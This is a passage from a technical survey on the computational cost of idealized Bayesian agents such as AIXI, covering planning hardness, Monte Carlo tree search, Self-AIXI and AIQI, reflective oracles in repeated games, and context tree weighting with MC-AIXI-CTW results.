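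Each environment is easy to plan for, since setting one variable correctly is enough. Prediction under the mixture is also easy, because a plan's expected reward is the fraction of constraints it satisfies. But a plan with an expected reward of 1 exists only if the formula has a solution, so finding the Bayes-optimal plan is NP-hard. Finding a nearly optimal plan can also be NP-hard. Random values satisfy 7/8 of the constraints on average, and Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above 7/8 is NP-hard, even for formulas that have a solution. So unless P = NP, no efficient planner can guarantee a reward within 0.1 of the best.

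Planning can be harder still when the agent observes only part of the environment's state. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that exact planning in a known POMDP is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory. Dobson and colleagues point out that this holds even if the dynamics never change and the observations contain no noise. They also cite a 2001 result by Christopher Lusena, Judy Goldsmith and Martin Mundhenk that finding a plan within a given relative error of the best is hard too. Even finding the best plan that uses only the current observation is NP-hard.

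Without a fixed horizon, exact planning is undecidable. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can always determine whether any plan succeeds with more than a given probability. With discounting, an algorithm can still find an ε-optimal plan by ignoring rewards beyond the effective horizon.

### Informative observations

These results allow observations that reveal almost nothing. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) instead assumes observability: if two beliefs about the state differ, the observations they predict must differ by at least γ times as much. For example, a sensor that correctly reports whether a switch is on 60 percent of the time has γ = 0.2. The agent's belief then soon stops depending on where it started, so a planner can ignore all but the recent history. It can find an ε-optimal plan in quasipolynomial time, roughly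 K^(log K) for a problem of size K. Under a standard assumption about how hard logical formulas are to solve, no algorithm can do substantially better.

Their own condition, decodability, is weaker. It requires a rule that guesses the state from a single observation and is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. If ρ = 1/2, the chance that ten guesses in a row are all wrong is at most 1/1024. A correct guess makes everything before it irrelevant. The planner can't tell which guesses were correct, but it can store the last ten steps together with a probability distribution over when the latest correct guess occurred. This summary takes far fewer values than the full history does, so dynamic programming becomes feasible. For S states, A actions, O observations and H steps, the running time is about

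$$\left(\frac{AOSH}{\varepsilon}\right)^{\log(H/\varepsilon)/\rho}$$

up to constants and a polynomial factor. With 100 states, 4 actions, 16 observations, 100 steps, ρ = 1/2 and ε = 1, this is about 10^53 if the constants are ignored. The full tree has about 10^180 branches, so the saving is enormous, but the result is still far from practical.

In the formula example, the agent sees nothing before the end, so no rule can guess the true candidate with probability above 1/1000 in every case. The exponent is then at least 500 times as large as it is with ρ = 1/2. Many Bayesian mixtures have this problem to some degree, because a single observation rarely identifies the true environment.

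*Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) gives a quasipolynomial-time algorithm that learns an unknown observable POMDP by acting in it.

### Monte Carlo tree search

In practice, planners often sample the tree instead of searching all of it. Monte Carlo tree search uses the agent's model to simulate one future at a time, and stores average rewards only for the branches it has visited. The best-known version, UCT, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced in 2006, chooses the action i with the highest value of

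$$\bar X_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln p}{n_i}}$$

at each point of a simulated future. Here $\bar X_i$ is the average reward after action i, $n_i$ is the number of times the search has tried that action, and p is the number of visits to the current point. Suppose one action has averaged 0.6 over 100 visits and another 0.4 over 10. Their scores are 0.91 and 1.37, so UCT tries the second action next, because it knows less about it.

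Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the probability of UCT choosing a suboptimal first action goes to zero as the number of simulations grows. UCT therefore eventually finds the best plan under the model. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) showed that this can take an extremely long time.

Their example is a chain of 20 choices between "continue" and "stop". Stopping at once gives a reward of 0.95, stopping after one step gives 0.90, and so on down to 0. Continuing all 20 times gives 1. Each step toward that best outcome lowers the reward for stopping, so the search keeps going back to stopping early.

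Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an oversight in the original proof and extended it to the search rule of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. They assume that AlphaZero's neural network gives no guidance and that the search may visit the same outcome repeatedly. Their formulas give these numbers for a chain of length 20:

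| Method | Simulated futures before it first finds the reward of 1 |
|---|---|
| Trying every sequence of actions | At most about 1 million |
| AlphaZero's rule, with an exploration constant of 4 | At least 2^256, or about 10^77 |
| UCT | More than 10 to the power 10^14 |

(For AlphaZero's rule, Orseau and Munos print 2^2048, but that figure seems to use natural logarithms where their formula has base 2.)

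Coquelin and Munos also proposed a safer version with a larger exploration bonus near the start of the tree. Its worst-case regret is only singly exponential in the depth. But it samples both actions almost equally for an exponentially long time, even if every outcome after one action is 1 and every outcome after the other is 0.

*Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) points out that such worst cases do not explain why UCT works well in Go with a limited number of simulations. The chain is unusual because the average reward misleads the search at every step. UCT does much better where good moves tend to lead to positions with high average rewards. MC-AIXI-CTW, the best-known implemented approximation of AIXI, plans with a variant of UCT.

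### Learning by acting

Finding the best action can be computationally hard even when there is almost nothing left to learn. In *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning*, Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025) constructed a class of reward functions for which two trials give enough information to identify the best action, but no polynomial-time algorithm can find it unless RP = NP, which is about as unlikely as P = NP. Finding a function in the class that fits the data is still easy. A simple class with the same properties has one known action whose reward encodes a logical formula. Every other action assigns values to the formula's variables and earns the full reward only if those values satisfy the formula. After trying the known action once, the agent knows the whole reward function, but it still has to find values that satisfy the formula.

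Exploration is a separate difficulty. In a block MDP, the agent sees complex observations, such as camera images, that come from a small number of hidden states, such as the rooms of a building. Each image determines the room, but the agent has to learn how. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024), in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, compared two tasks in such environments:

- In regression, the learner receives independent images with noisy labels whose average depends only on the room, and has to predict that average for new images.
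- In exploration, the agent has to find a set of policies that together reach every room nearly as reliably as possible.

For some families of block MDPs, exploration provably takes longer than regression by a factor larger than any chosen power of the problem's size. This size combines the horizon, the numbers of actions and hidden states, and the logarithm of the number of possible decoding rules.

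The proof assumes that noisy parities are hard to learn. Each string of bits has a parity, which is odd or even depending on the number of positions where both it and a secret string have a 1. The learner sees random strings with their parities, but each parity is wrong with probability 1/2 − δ. "Hard to learn" here means that the time needed to find the secret string grows faster than any polynomial in 1/δ.

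A two-step example shows how this separates the tasks. The hidden state is one bit, which the agent's action either flips or leaves unchanged. Each observation contains an encrypted copy of the hidden bit, a random string, and the string's noisy parity. The noise leaves the parity right with probability 1/2 + δ, and a hidden bit of 1 then reverses it. In regression, the learner also gets a label that matches the hidden bit with probability 1/2 + ε. Using the label to cancel the hidden bit gives a parity that is right with probability 1/2 + 2δε. An explorer has no labels, so it can cancel the hidden bit only by combining the two observations of an episode. This also combines their noise, so the resulting parity is right with probability 1/2 + 2δ². With δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.25, the learner's parities are right 50.5 percent of the time and the explorer's 50.02 percent.

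In this small example, random actions reach each state half the time, so exploration is hard only if the agent has to reach a chosen state almost every time. The full proof uses longer episodes, where random actions reach some states very rarely.

Golowich and colleagues also proved, under a different cryptographic assumption, that even if regression takes no computing time, no efficient algorithm can find rewarding policies in every block MDP. In their construction, every fixed sequence of actions leads to the same distribution of hidden states, so the agent cannot create labels that would tell the states apart. Regression is enough if episodes last one step, if the hidden dynamics are deterministic, or if someone supplies data that already cover the environment.

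However, regression is a weaker ability than Bayesian prediction. In the two-step example, an agent with the exact mixture could use it to find the probability of each reward after each action. The result therefore shows that acting is harder than learning from labeled examples, while the formula example shows that acting can be harder than Bayesian prediction.

*Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (Rohatgi and Foster, 2025) shows that, under a mild condition, exploration in block MDPs is efficient exactly when the agent can solve a regression problem whose labels depend on the hidden states of two observations, instead of one as in ordinary regression. If the agent can return to any observation it has already seen, ordinary regression is enough. An agent with a resettable simulator therefore has a computational advantage over one that cannot undo its actions.

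Another line of work doesn't count the computation needed to make each plan. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Double Oracle Efficiency* (2026) gives an algorithm for linear MDPs, where the dynamics are linear in known features. Its regret grows as T^(3/4) over T episodes, and it fits a model and computes a policy only about H log T times each, where H is the horizon. This greatly reduces how often the agent has to plan, but not how much computation each plan takes.

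### Self-AIXI

Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023 to replace AIXI's planner with a prediction of the agent's own behavior. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has the usual mixture ξ over environments and a second mixture ζ over policies, which it updates on its own past actions. It then chooses

$$a^*=\arg\max_a Q_{\xi}^{\zeta}(h,a)$$

where $Q_{\xi}^{\zeta}(h,a)$ is the expected reward if the agent takes action a now and afterward acts as ζ predicts. The agent can estimate this by simulation. With 4 actions, a horizon of 10 and 10,000 simulated futures per action, it needs 400,000 simulated steps instead of 10^18 branches.

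The agent improves only its next action, but with experience, better later actions can lead it to choose better earlier ones. Suppose going left gives a reward of 0.5, while going right gives 1 if the agent then presses the correct button and 0 otherwise. If Self-AIXI predicts that it will press the wrong button, it goes left. If it ever goes right, it compares the two buttons and presses the correct one. After enough such visits, ζ predicts the correct button, the estimated value of going right rises to 1, and the agent chooses to go right.

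An agent that never went right would never make this correction. *A Model-Free Universal AI* criticizes the original convergence proof for using an unjustified assumption to rule out such problems. It repairs the proof by making the agent take a random action with a small probability τ. The modified agent is asymptotically ε-optimal, where ε depends on τ. The proof still requires ζ to give positive weight to the agent's actual policy, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also stresses. This condition is harder to meet than ordinary realizability because the policy depends on ζ.

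### AIQI

*A Model-Free Universal AI* also removes the environment model. Its agent, Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI), directly predicts its return, the discounted reward over the next H steps. The agent rounds returns down to one of M levels and uses a Bayesian mixture over return predictors to estimate the average return of each action. It acts at random with probability τ and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate.

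The agent learns an action's return only H steps later. It therefore inserts past returns into the history every N steps, where N is at least H, so that each return is known before the next prediction in the same series. It has N such series, each with a different starting point, and uses them in turn.

The paper proves that AIQI is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal, meaning that with probability 1, its value eventually stays within ε of the best possible. AIXI has no such guarantee. The proof for AIQI requires the mixture to contain the true distribution of the agent's returns, which again depends on the agent's own policy. Like other asymptotic guarantees, this one does not prevent the agent from falling into a trap first.

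With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires a τ of at most 0.0001, at least 10,000 return levels, a return horizon of 917 steps and an interval of at least 1,307. With four actions, the proof guarantees the result only once the prediction error in total variation is below about 10^−1800. This threshold is so small because the proof has to cover every sequence of up to 391 actions, and random exploration almost never produces a particular one. The agent may do well much sooner, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

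AIQI also needs to learn from data it generated itself. If it learns from another agent that always went right and pressed the wrong button, it predicts a return of 0 for going right, so it goes left. AIXI could use the same data to learn how the buttons work. The paper proves that AIQI can fail this way even in environments where AIXI, given the same history, would become optimal.

### Where the difficulty goes

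Suppose an environment shows the agent a new logical formula in each episode, lets it set the variables one by one, and gives a reward of 1 if the result is a solution. If one-way functions exist, the environment can efficiently generate formulas that have solutions but that no efficient algorithm can usually solve. This environment is easy to simulate, but for a small enough ε, an ε-optimal agent has to solve most of the formulas.

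AIQI does so by comparing two predicted returns for each variable, so 200 predictions would solve a formula with 100 variables. Its return predictor therefore cannot be efficient. Self-AIXI's environment model can be efficient, but its self-model has to predict actions that solve the formula. Both agents avoid the planner's search only by requiring a predictor that already accounts for what the search would find.

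This can still be a large practical gain. Expectimax repeats its full search at every cycle, even if the best action is always the same, while a learned predictor only has to be as complex as good behavior in the environment requires. For example, if a short rule determines the winning move in a game, the predictor can learn the rule once and then apply it with little computation.

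## Can a prior contain agents as powerful as the one that holds it?

A prior can contain agents as powerful as the one that holds it, but the best-known way to do this for a rich class of agents relies on an oracle that no algorithm can compute. AIXI's own prior lacks this property because it covers only environments whose probabilities an algorithm can approximate from below, and no algorithm can approximate AIXI's behavior that way. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out, a world containing a second AIXI is therefore outside AIXI's prior. AIXI would still predict that world about as well as any computable predictor could, but its predictions might never converge to the truth.

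### Why adding the missing agents fails

If two agents each try to predict the other by running its program, neither ever acts, because agent 1 runs agent 2's program, which runs agent 1's program, and so on without end.

Bayesian agents face a similar regress. Suppose agent 1's prior leaves out agent 2's policy. Adding that policy with a small weight fixes the omission but changes agent 1's beliefs, which may change its best policy. If the new policy is outside agent 2's prior, agent 2 has to add it, which may change agent 2's policy. To stop the regress, we need a class of policies that already contains the best policies for agents who use that class as their prior.

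Time limits do not remove the problem. Suppose a class contains all policies with programs of up to 20 bits that take at most 1,000 steps per action. There are about 2 million such programs, so a Bayesian agent that runs them all needs about 2 billion steps per action, which puts it far outside the class. If the limit rises to 2 billion steps, the agent needs about 4 × 10^15. A better algorithm might need fewer steps, but it can't be a few bits and a few steps below the limits, because the class would then also contain the program that defeats it in Putnam's argument.

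### Learning to play an equilibrium

Game theorists studied this problem before AIXI existed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, where no player can gain by changing only its own policy. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by doing so. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer asked whether players who start out uncertain about each other would learn to play such an equilibrium. They considered infinitely repeated games, in which the same players play the same game every round and see each other's actions.

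In Kalai and Lehrer's model, each player knows its own payoffs and follows a policy that is optimal under its beliefs. They proved that if those beliefs give positive probability to the policies the other players actually follow, a condition called the grain of truth, then with probability 1 the play eventually comes close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium, for any ε above zero. The proof relies on the merging of opinions, which makes each player's predictions accurate over time. Each player is already playing a best response to its predictions, so its play becomes close to a best response to what the others actually do. The players don't need to know each other's payoffs or assume that the others are rational.

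One of Kalai and Lehrer's examples is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 in a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The class contains policies that cooperate up to some round, or forever, but defect permanently once the other player has defected. If a patient player expects the other to cooperate through round 10 and then defect, its best response is to cooperate through round 9 and defect from round 10 on. That policy is also in the class. For every prior over the class, the class contains a best response for a patient player.

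Adding a single policy to the class can break the property. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give the example of tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last action. A player that has defected once against tit-for-tat may do best to accept one defection in return and keep cooperating, but no policy in the enlarged class does this.

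### Why rational players rarely meet the condition

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 gets 1 if the choices match, player 2 gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0. Suppose both players follow deterministic policies and have learned to predict each other perfectly. Player 1 would then match player 2's choice, while player 2 would choose the opposite of player 1's, but they can't both succeed. At least one of them has to randomize. But a player that maximizes expected reward has no reason to randomize unless its two actions have exactly equal value.

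John Nachbar turned this difficulty into general theorems in 1997 and 2005. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, describe the result as a conflict between four requirements. In games like matching pennies, no class of policies meets all of them:

- Each player learns to predict the others.
- Simple changes to a policy in the class, such as swapping the names of two actions, give another policy in the class.
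- For every randomized policy in the class, there is a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the randomized policy gives more than some fixed probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001) showed that even slight uncertainty about payoffs can prevent learning. They added a small random amount to each payoff in games such as matching pennies. With probability 1, a player's two actions then never have exactly equal value, so rational players do not randomize, and they fail to learn to predict each other.

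### What a reflective oracle answers

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015. An oracle is a black box that programs can query for yes-or-no answers. A query to a reflective oracle consists of a randomized program T, an input x and a number p, and the question is whether T outputs 1 on x with a probability above p. T may query the same oracle, so the answers have to be correct even for programs whose behavior depends on them. The requirements are

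$$\Pr[T(x)=1]>p\;\Rightarrow\;\text{yes},\qquad \Pr[T(x)=0]>1-p\;\Rightarrow\;\text{no}$$

If neither condition holds, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random.

This freedom avoids the usual diagonal paradox. A program can ask the oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability above 1/2, and then do the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. Answering yes 60 percent of the time also fails, because the program then outputs 1 with probability 0.4, and the oracle should always have answered no. But if the oracle answers yes exactly half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. Neither condition then applies, so random answers are allowed.

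The oracle also handles programs that may never finish. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for p below 0.3 and no for p above 0.5. In Wyeth and colleagues' version, the answers switch at a single point in between, such as 0.4, which in effect divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs. Every program then has a complete probability distribution. A program can find any of these probabilities to within 1/1000 with ten queries by halving the range each time.

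A fixed-point theorem, similar to the one that proves Nash equilibria exist, shows that reflective oracles exist. Leike and colleagues prove that no program can use one to solve the halting problem, because the random answers remove too much information. They also construct a limit-computable reflective oracle.

### A class that contains its own agents

Every randomized program that can query a fixed reflective oracle defines an environment, with the oracle filling in any missing probability. These environments include every computable one. Leike and colleagues show that programs with the same oracle can also carry out everything a Bayesian agent over this class of environments needs to do.

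A program that queries the oracle can compute the agent's beliefs, which are a Bayesian mixture over the class, so the mixture is also in the class. Such a program can also compute the best achievable value after each action to any accuracy, because rewards far in the future add very little to that value.

That leaves the choice of action. If two actions a and b are exactly tied, a finite calculation may never reveal it. The agent therefore uses a program T that outputs 1 with probability

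$$\frac{V(a)-V(b)+1}{2}$$

where V is the value of each action, and queries the oracle about whether this is above 1/2. If V(a) is 0.7 and V(b) is 0.6, the probability is 0.55, the answer is yes and the agent takes a. In a tie the answer may be random, but then both actions are equally good.

The Bayes-optimal policy is therefore also a program with access to the oracle. A computable game combined with other such agents is an environment in the class, so each agent's prior has a grain of truth.

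Deterministic optimal policies exist too, but they are usually outside the class, so the class does not meet the requirement about deterministic policies in Nachbar's theorem. For example, the class contains a policy that in round t looks up what program number t on the list would do and does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class is on the list, so each one eventually takes an action to which this policy gives probability zero. Foster and Young's theorem does not apply either, because it needs payoffs shifted by arbitrary real numbers, and no program in the class can compute most of these. Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle can fill in missing probabilities so that two actions have exactly equal value.

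### Two such agents play matching pennies

Suppose first that both agents know the game and each other's programs, and care only about the current round. Agent 1 chooses heads with probability p and agent 2 with probability q. For agent 1, heads is worth q and tails 1 − q, so the probability in its query is q. If q were above 1/2, agent 1 would always choose heads, agent 2 would respond with tails, and q would be 0. If q were below 1/2, agent 1 would always choose tails, agent 2 would respond with heads, and q would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so q must be 1/2, and the same reasoning gives p = 1/2. The agents play the game's only Nash equilibrium, although neither has a rule for randomizing.

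Now suppose the agents know the game but have to learn about each other. Agent 1 expects heads from agent 2 with probability 0.55, so it chooses heads. If agent 2 predicts this, it chooses tails, and agent 1 loses 1.15 bits on its prediction. But if agent 1's prior gives agent 2's policy a weight of 2^−1000, its expected excess loss over all time is at most 1,000 bits. Agent 2 can therefore exploit errors at least this large in at most about 870 rounds on average.

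Wyeth and colleagues prove that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to such agents in every computable repeated game. The 2016 paper had claimed this without a full proof. It also said the agents need to know that the others are Bayesian, which turns out to be unnecessary. Wyeth and colleagues construct a single policy in the class that dominates all the others, so each agent can use it as its belief about any opponent. In matching pennies with heavy discounting, play approaches even odds.

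If the agents do not know what game they are playing, a grain of truth is no longer enough. In an example from Leike and colleagues, agent 1 repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and agent 2 always chooses heads. Agent 1 wins two-thirds of the rounds and agent 2 wins a third, though either could win every round by changing its policy. Both accurately predict what happens throughout, but each has a dogmatic prior under which deviating leads to disaster, so neither ever deviates.

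Thompson sampling solves this problem because the agents sometimes act on a hypothesis that makes deviating worthwhile. In any computable game with several agents, the probability that each agent's policy is within ε of the best response goes to 1. The agents do not need to know that the others exist. But they learn nothing about situations that never arise, and the result does not account for what they have already lost in traps.

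| Agents | What they know at the start | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | The game and each other's policies | A Nash equilibrium, optimal even after events that never happen |
| Bayes-optimal | The rules of a repeated game | Play close to an ε-Nash equilibrium |
| Bayes-optimal | Neither the game nor the other agents | No guarantee |
| Thompson sampling | Neither the game nor the other agents | An ε-Nash equilibrium with probability approaching 1 |

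### The agents have to share an oracle

All these results assume that the agents use the same reflective oracle. There are many reflective oracles, and they can give different answers in games with several equilibria. Suppose two drivers each get a reward of 1 if they choose the same side of the road and 0 otherwise. Under one oracle, both drivers keep left, and under another, both keep right. If the drivers use different oracles, they may crash, each certain that the other would choose the same side.

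A learning agent could recover from this mistake, because "always keep right" is a computable policy and so is in its class. But its class need not contain a Bayesian agent that relies on a different oracle. Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is hard to justify for separate agents, but suggest that it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind.

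The assumption is more natural when an agent predicts itself. Self-AIXI replaces planning with predictions of its own behavior. The original proposal assumed that the agent's policy belongs to the class it uses to predict itself, but didn't show that such a class exists. Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to build a version that meets this assumption. One technical condition in the convergence proof remains unverified.

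### Agents that predict their own actions

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, while *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines them. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts, and the agent updates the weights of these universes on both. Its own actions can therefore be evidence about other agents, for example when they may be running the same program.

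In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, suppose the agent gives weight s to a universe where the other player is an exact copy that always makes the same choice. In the remaining universe, the other player's choice is an independent coin flip. Both universes give the agent itself an even chance of cooperating, so its choice does not change their weights. If it cooperates, the other player cooperates with probability (1 + s)/2. If it defects, that probability is (1 − s)/2. The expected rewards are

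$$\text{cooperate: }1+s,\qquad \text{defect: }2-s$$

With s = 0.8, cooperating has an expected value of 1.8 and defecting 1.2. An agent that treats its own choice as uninformative expects the other player to cooperate half the time in either case, so it values cooperating at 1 and defecting at 2. Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected value, given that the agent takes it. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes, so it recommends defecting even against an exact copy.

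The universal prior favors universes with similar agents because those universes have shorter descriptions. Two unrelated policies of 1,000 bits each take about 2,000 bits to describe, but two copies of one such policy take little more than 1,000. If an agent considers the two copies together, the bound on its total prediction loss is therefore about half as large as if it considers them separately. The actual loss in a particular universe may be no smaller, but averaged over the prior, combined beliefs never predict worse than separate ones.

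The convergence results assume that the agent's mixture dominates the true universe, which includes the agent's own policy. They also assume that the mixture gives every finite history a positive probability, so that the agent can evaluate actions it does not expect to take. The first assumption is unusually hard to check, because changing the prior can change the agent's policy and therefore the universe that the prior has to contain. Applying the ordinary Solomonoff prior to the combined sequence of actions and percepts does not work, because an agent that plans with it is again outside its own class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* solves this by extending the reflective-oracle construction. It also proves that an alternative exists, the Reflective Universal Inductor, a universal predictor that the programs in its own hypothesis class can use.

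Under these assumptions, the agents' predictions of themselves and each other become accurate. In repeated games, their play approaches what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, where each agent's policy is nearly optimal according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to those of others. This is weaker than convergence to a Nash equilibrium. Two agents may cooperate forever because each believes that if it defected, the other would too. They then never find out whether this is true, much like the agent that never tries an unfamiliar action.

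### What these constructions cost

An agent with a reflective oracle can choose between two actions with a single query, but answering that query without the oracle may take an enormous amount of computation. Even queries about fast programs that never use the oracle can be NP-hard, for the same reason that inference in Bayesian networks is. For example, if a program assigns random values to a formula's 100 variables and outputs 1 when they satisfy it, asking whether the probability of a 1 is above 2^−101 decides whether the formula has a solution.

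Less precise answers are easier to get. Running a fast program 10,000 times usually estimates the probability of a given output to within 0.01. But sampling is not enough when programs query the oracle about each other, because the oracle's answers about them must be consistent. Finding consistent answers can amount to finding a Nash equilibrium. Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng showed in 2006 that approximating an equilibrium is probably hard even in two-player games, if the permitted error shrinks polynomially as the number of actions grows.

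Leike and colleagues use a search to construct their limit-computable oracle. At stage k, the algorithm looks for answers to the first k queries that are consistent when every program runs for k steps. Each answer is a probability in multiples of 2^−k. If the algorithm cannot extend its current answers to the next stage, it changes earlier ones. At stage 10, there are 1,025^10, or about 10^30, possible sets of answers, although the search does not have to try them all. The answers to any fixed set of queries eventually stop changing materially, but the proof gives no bound on when. Wyeth and colleagues extend the construction to larger sets of actions and percepts, also without a bound on the running time.

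Efficient grains of truth exist for narrow classes. In the prisoner's dilemma example, an agent only needs a weight for each round in which the other player might start to defect, and it can easily calculate the best round to start defecting itself. Neither Leike and colleagues nor Wyeth and colleagues offer an efficient version for a rich class, and cryptography limits what such a version could achieve. If an opponent in matching pennies plays the output of the pseudorandom generator with the 128-bit key, an exact Bayesian agent soon wins almost every round, while an efficient agent wins only about half.

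## What have implemented approximations achieved?

Some programs match an exact Bayesian mixture over a narrow class of environments, but no experiment has shown that a program comes close to Solomonoff induction or AIXI. Nobody can compute the predictions of either ideal, so researchers can't directly measure how close a program comes to them. They have instead compared programs with exact mixtures over smaller classes, compared programs' scores with each other, or noted similarities between programs and a Bayesian predictor. Only the comparisons with exact mixtures test closeness, because a program can score well without being close to any particular mixture.

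### Context tree weighting

In 1995, Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published context tree weighting (CTW), an algorithm for predicting bits. It computes an exact Bayesian mixture over a very large class of sources with short memories.

Each source in the class is a prediction suffix tree, which sets the probability of the next bit from at most the last D bits, where D is fixed. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) gives an example in which the next bit is 1 with probability 0.1 if the last bit was a 1. If the last bit was a 0, the probability is 0.3 if the bit before it was a 1 and 0.5 if it was a 0.

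There are 5 possible tree shapes of depth at most 2, 458,330 of depth at most 5 and about 10^181 of depth at most 10, so no algorithm could update their weights one at a time. CTW instead keeps two counts for each context n (a context is a string of most recent bits): the number of zeros, a, and the number of ones, b, that have followed it. If no earlier bits matter, it estimates the probability of another 1 as (b + 1/2)/(a + b + 1), which is a variant of Laplace's rule. Multiplying these estimates over all the bits that followed the context gives their joint probability, KT(n). The algorithm then works upward from the longest contexts:

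$$P(n)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KT}(n)+\tfrac12\,P(n0)\,P(n1)$$

The first term covers the trees that stop at this context. The second covers the trees that also look one bit further back, where n0 and n1 are the two longer contexts. Contexts at depth D are not split, so there P(n) is KT(n). Multiplying out the products would give one term for every tree, so the value for the empty context is the exact mixture.

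For example, suppose D is 1, the bit before the data is 0, and the data are 1, 0, 1, 0. The tree that doesn't use the past gives these data a probability of 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/128. The tree that uses the last bit separates the data into two ones after zeros and two zeros after ones. It gives each pair a probability of 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, for a total of 9/64. The mixture averages 3/128 and 9/64 to get 21/256, and the second tree has a posterior weight of 6/7. That tree gives the next bit a 5/6 chance of being 1 and the other gives it 1/2, so the mixture gives it 11/14.

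The repeated halving also sets the prior. Each node halves a tree's prior weight, except for end nodes at the maximum depth D, so larger trees get less weight. Veness and colleagues' example tree has five nodes and a prior weight of 1/32 if D is above 2. A new bit changes only the D + 1 contexts that match the current history, so each update takes time proportional to D, regardless of the history's length.

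### MC-AIXI-CTW

In *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), Veness, Ng and colleagues adapted CTW to serve as the learning component of an agent. The agent encodes its actions and percepts as bits, and uses the action bits as context without predicting them. The 2011 version uses a separate tree for each percept bit, so that reward bits and observation bits do not share statistics.

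The agent plans with a version of UCT that searches over histories instead of states. In each simulation, it draws percepts from the CTW mixture, updating the mixture on each one, until it reaches the search horizon. It then reverses the updates before the next simulation. The plan therefore accounts for what the agent would learn along the way.

Veness and colleagues had only enough computing power to search 2 to 12 cycles ahead. The benefits of gathering information often come later than that, so such a short search will undervalue it. They therefore added a rule, absent from AIXI, that made the agent act at random during learning with a probability that started at 0.9 or more and declined over time.

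### Scores on small problems

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small problems without giving it the rules. In one, Tiger, one of two doors hides a tiger and the other hides gold. Opening the door with the gold gives a reward of 10, and opening the one with the tiger gives −100. Listening gives −1 and reports the right location 85 percent of the time. Opening the door that seems safe has an expected reward of −6.5 after one report and 6.7 after two matching reports, so the agent has to remember what it heard.

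The table lists what the agent needed to perform at or near the optimum. In the last column, the tree search is replaced by a simpler planner, which tries each first action and then acts at random in its simulations.

| Problem | Cycles of experience | Simulated futures per action | Search time per action | Average reward | Average reward with the simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with four cells | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.50 | 0.50 |
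| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 s | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe against a random player | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a biased player | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.06 | 0.06 |

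Tree search made a large difference only in Extended Tiger, where the agent has to listen while sitting down and then stand up before it can open a door. Veness and colleagues attribute this to their choice of problems, most of which depend more on an accurate model than on planning several steps ahead. The experiments are therefore much better evidence for CTW than for the planner.

The agent matched or beat two competitors, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on all eight problems. U-Tree groups histories into states with a statistical test, and Active-LZ predicts using Lempel–Ziv compression. Active-LZ learned much more slowly and could not run on tic-tac-toe because it must list every possible percept in each cycle. U-Tree did well on most problems but became too slow for long runs. No public version of U-Tree existed, so Veness and colleagues wrote their own, though they tuned its settings for each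 problem.

"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" also tests its agent on a version of Pac-Man with about 10^60 states, in which the agent sees only nearby walls and gets limited signals about food and ghosts. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. Its scores rose with both experience and search, but nobody knows the best possible score.

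### What the agent gave up

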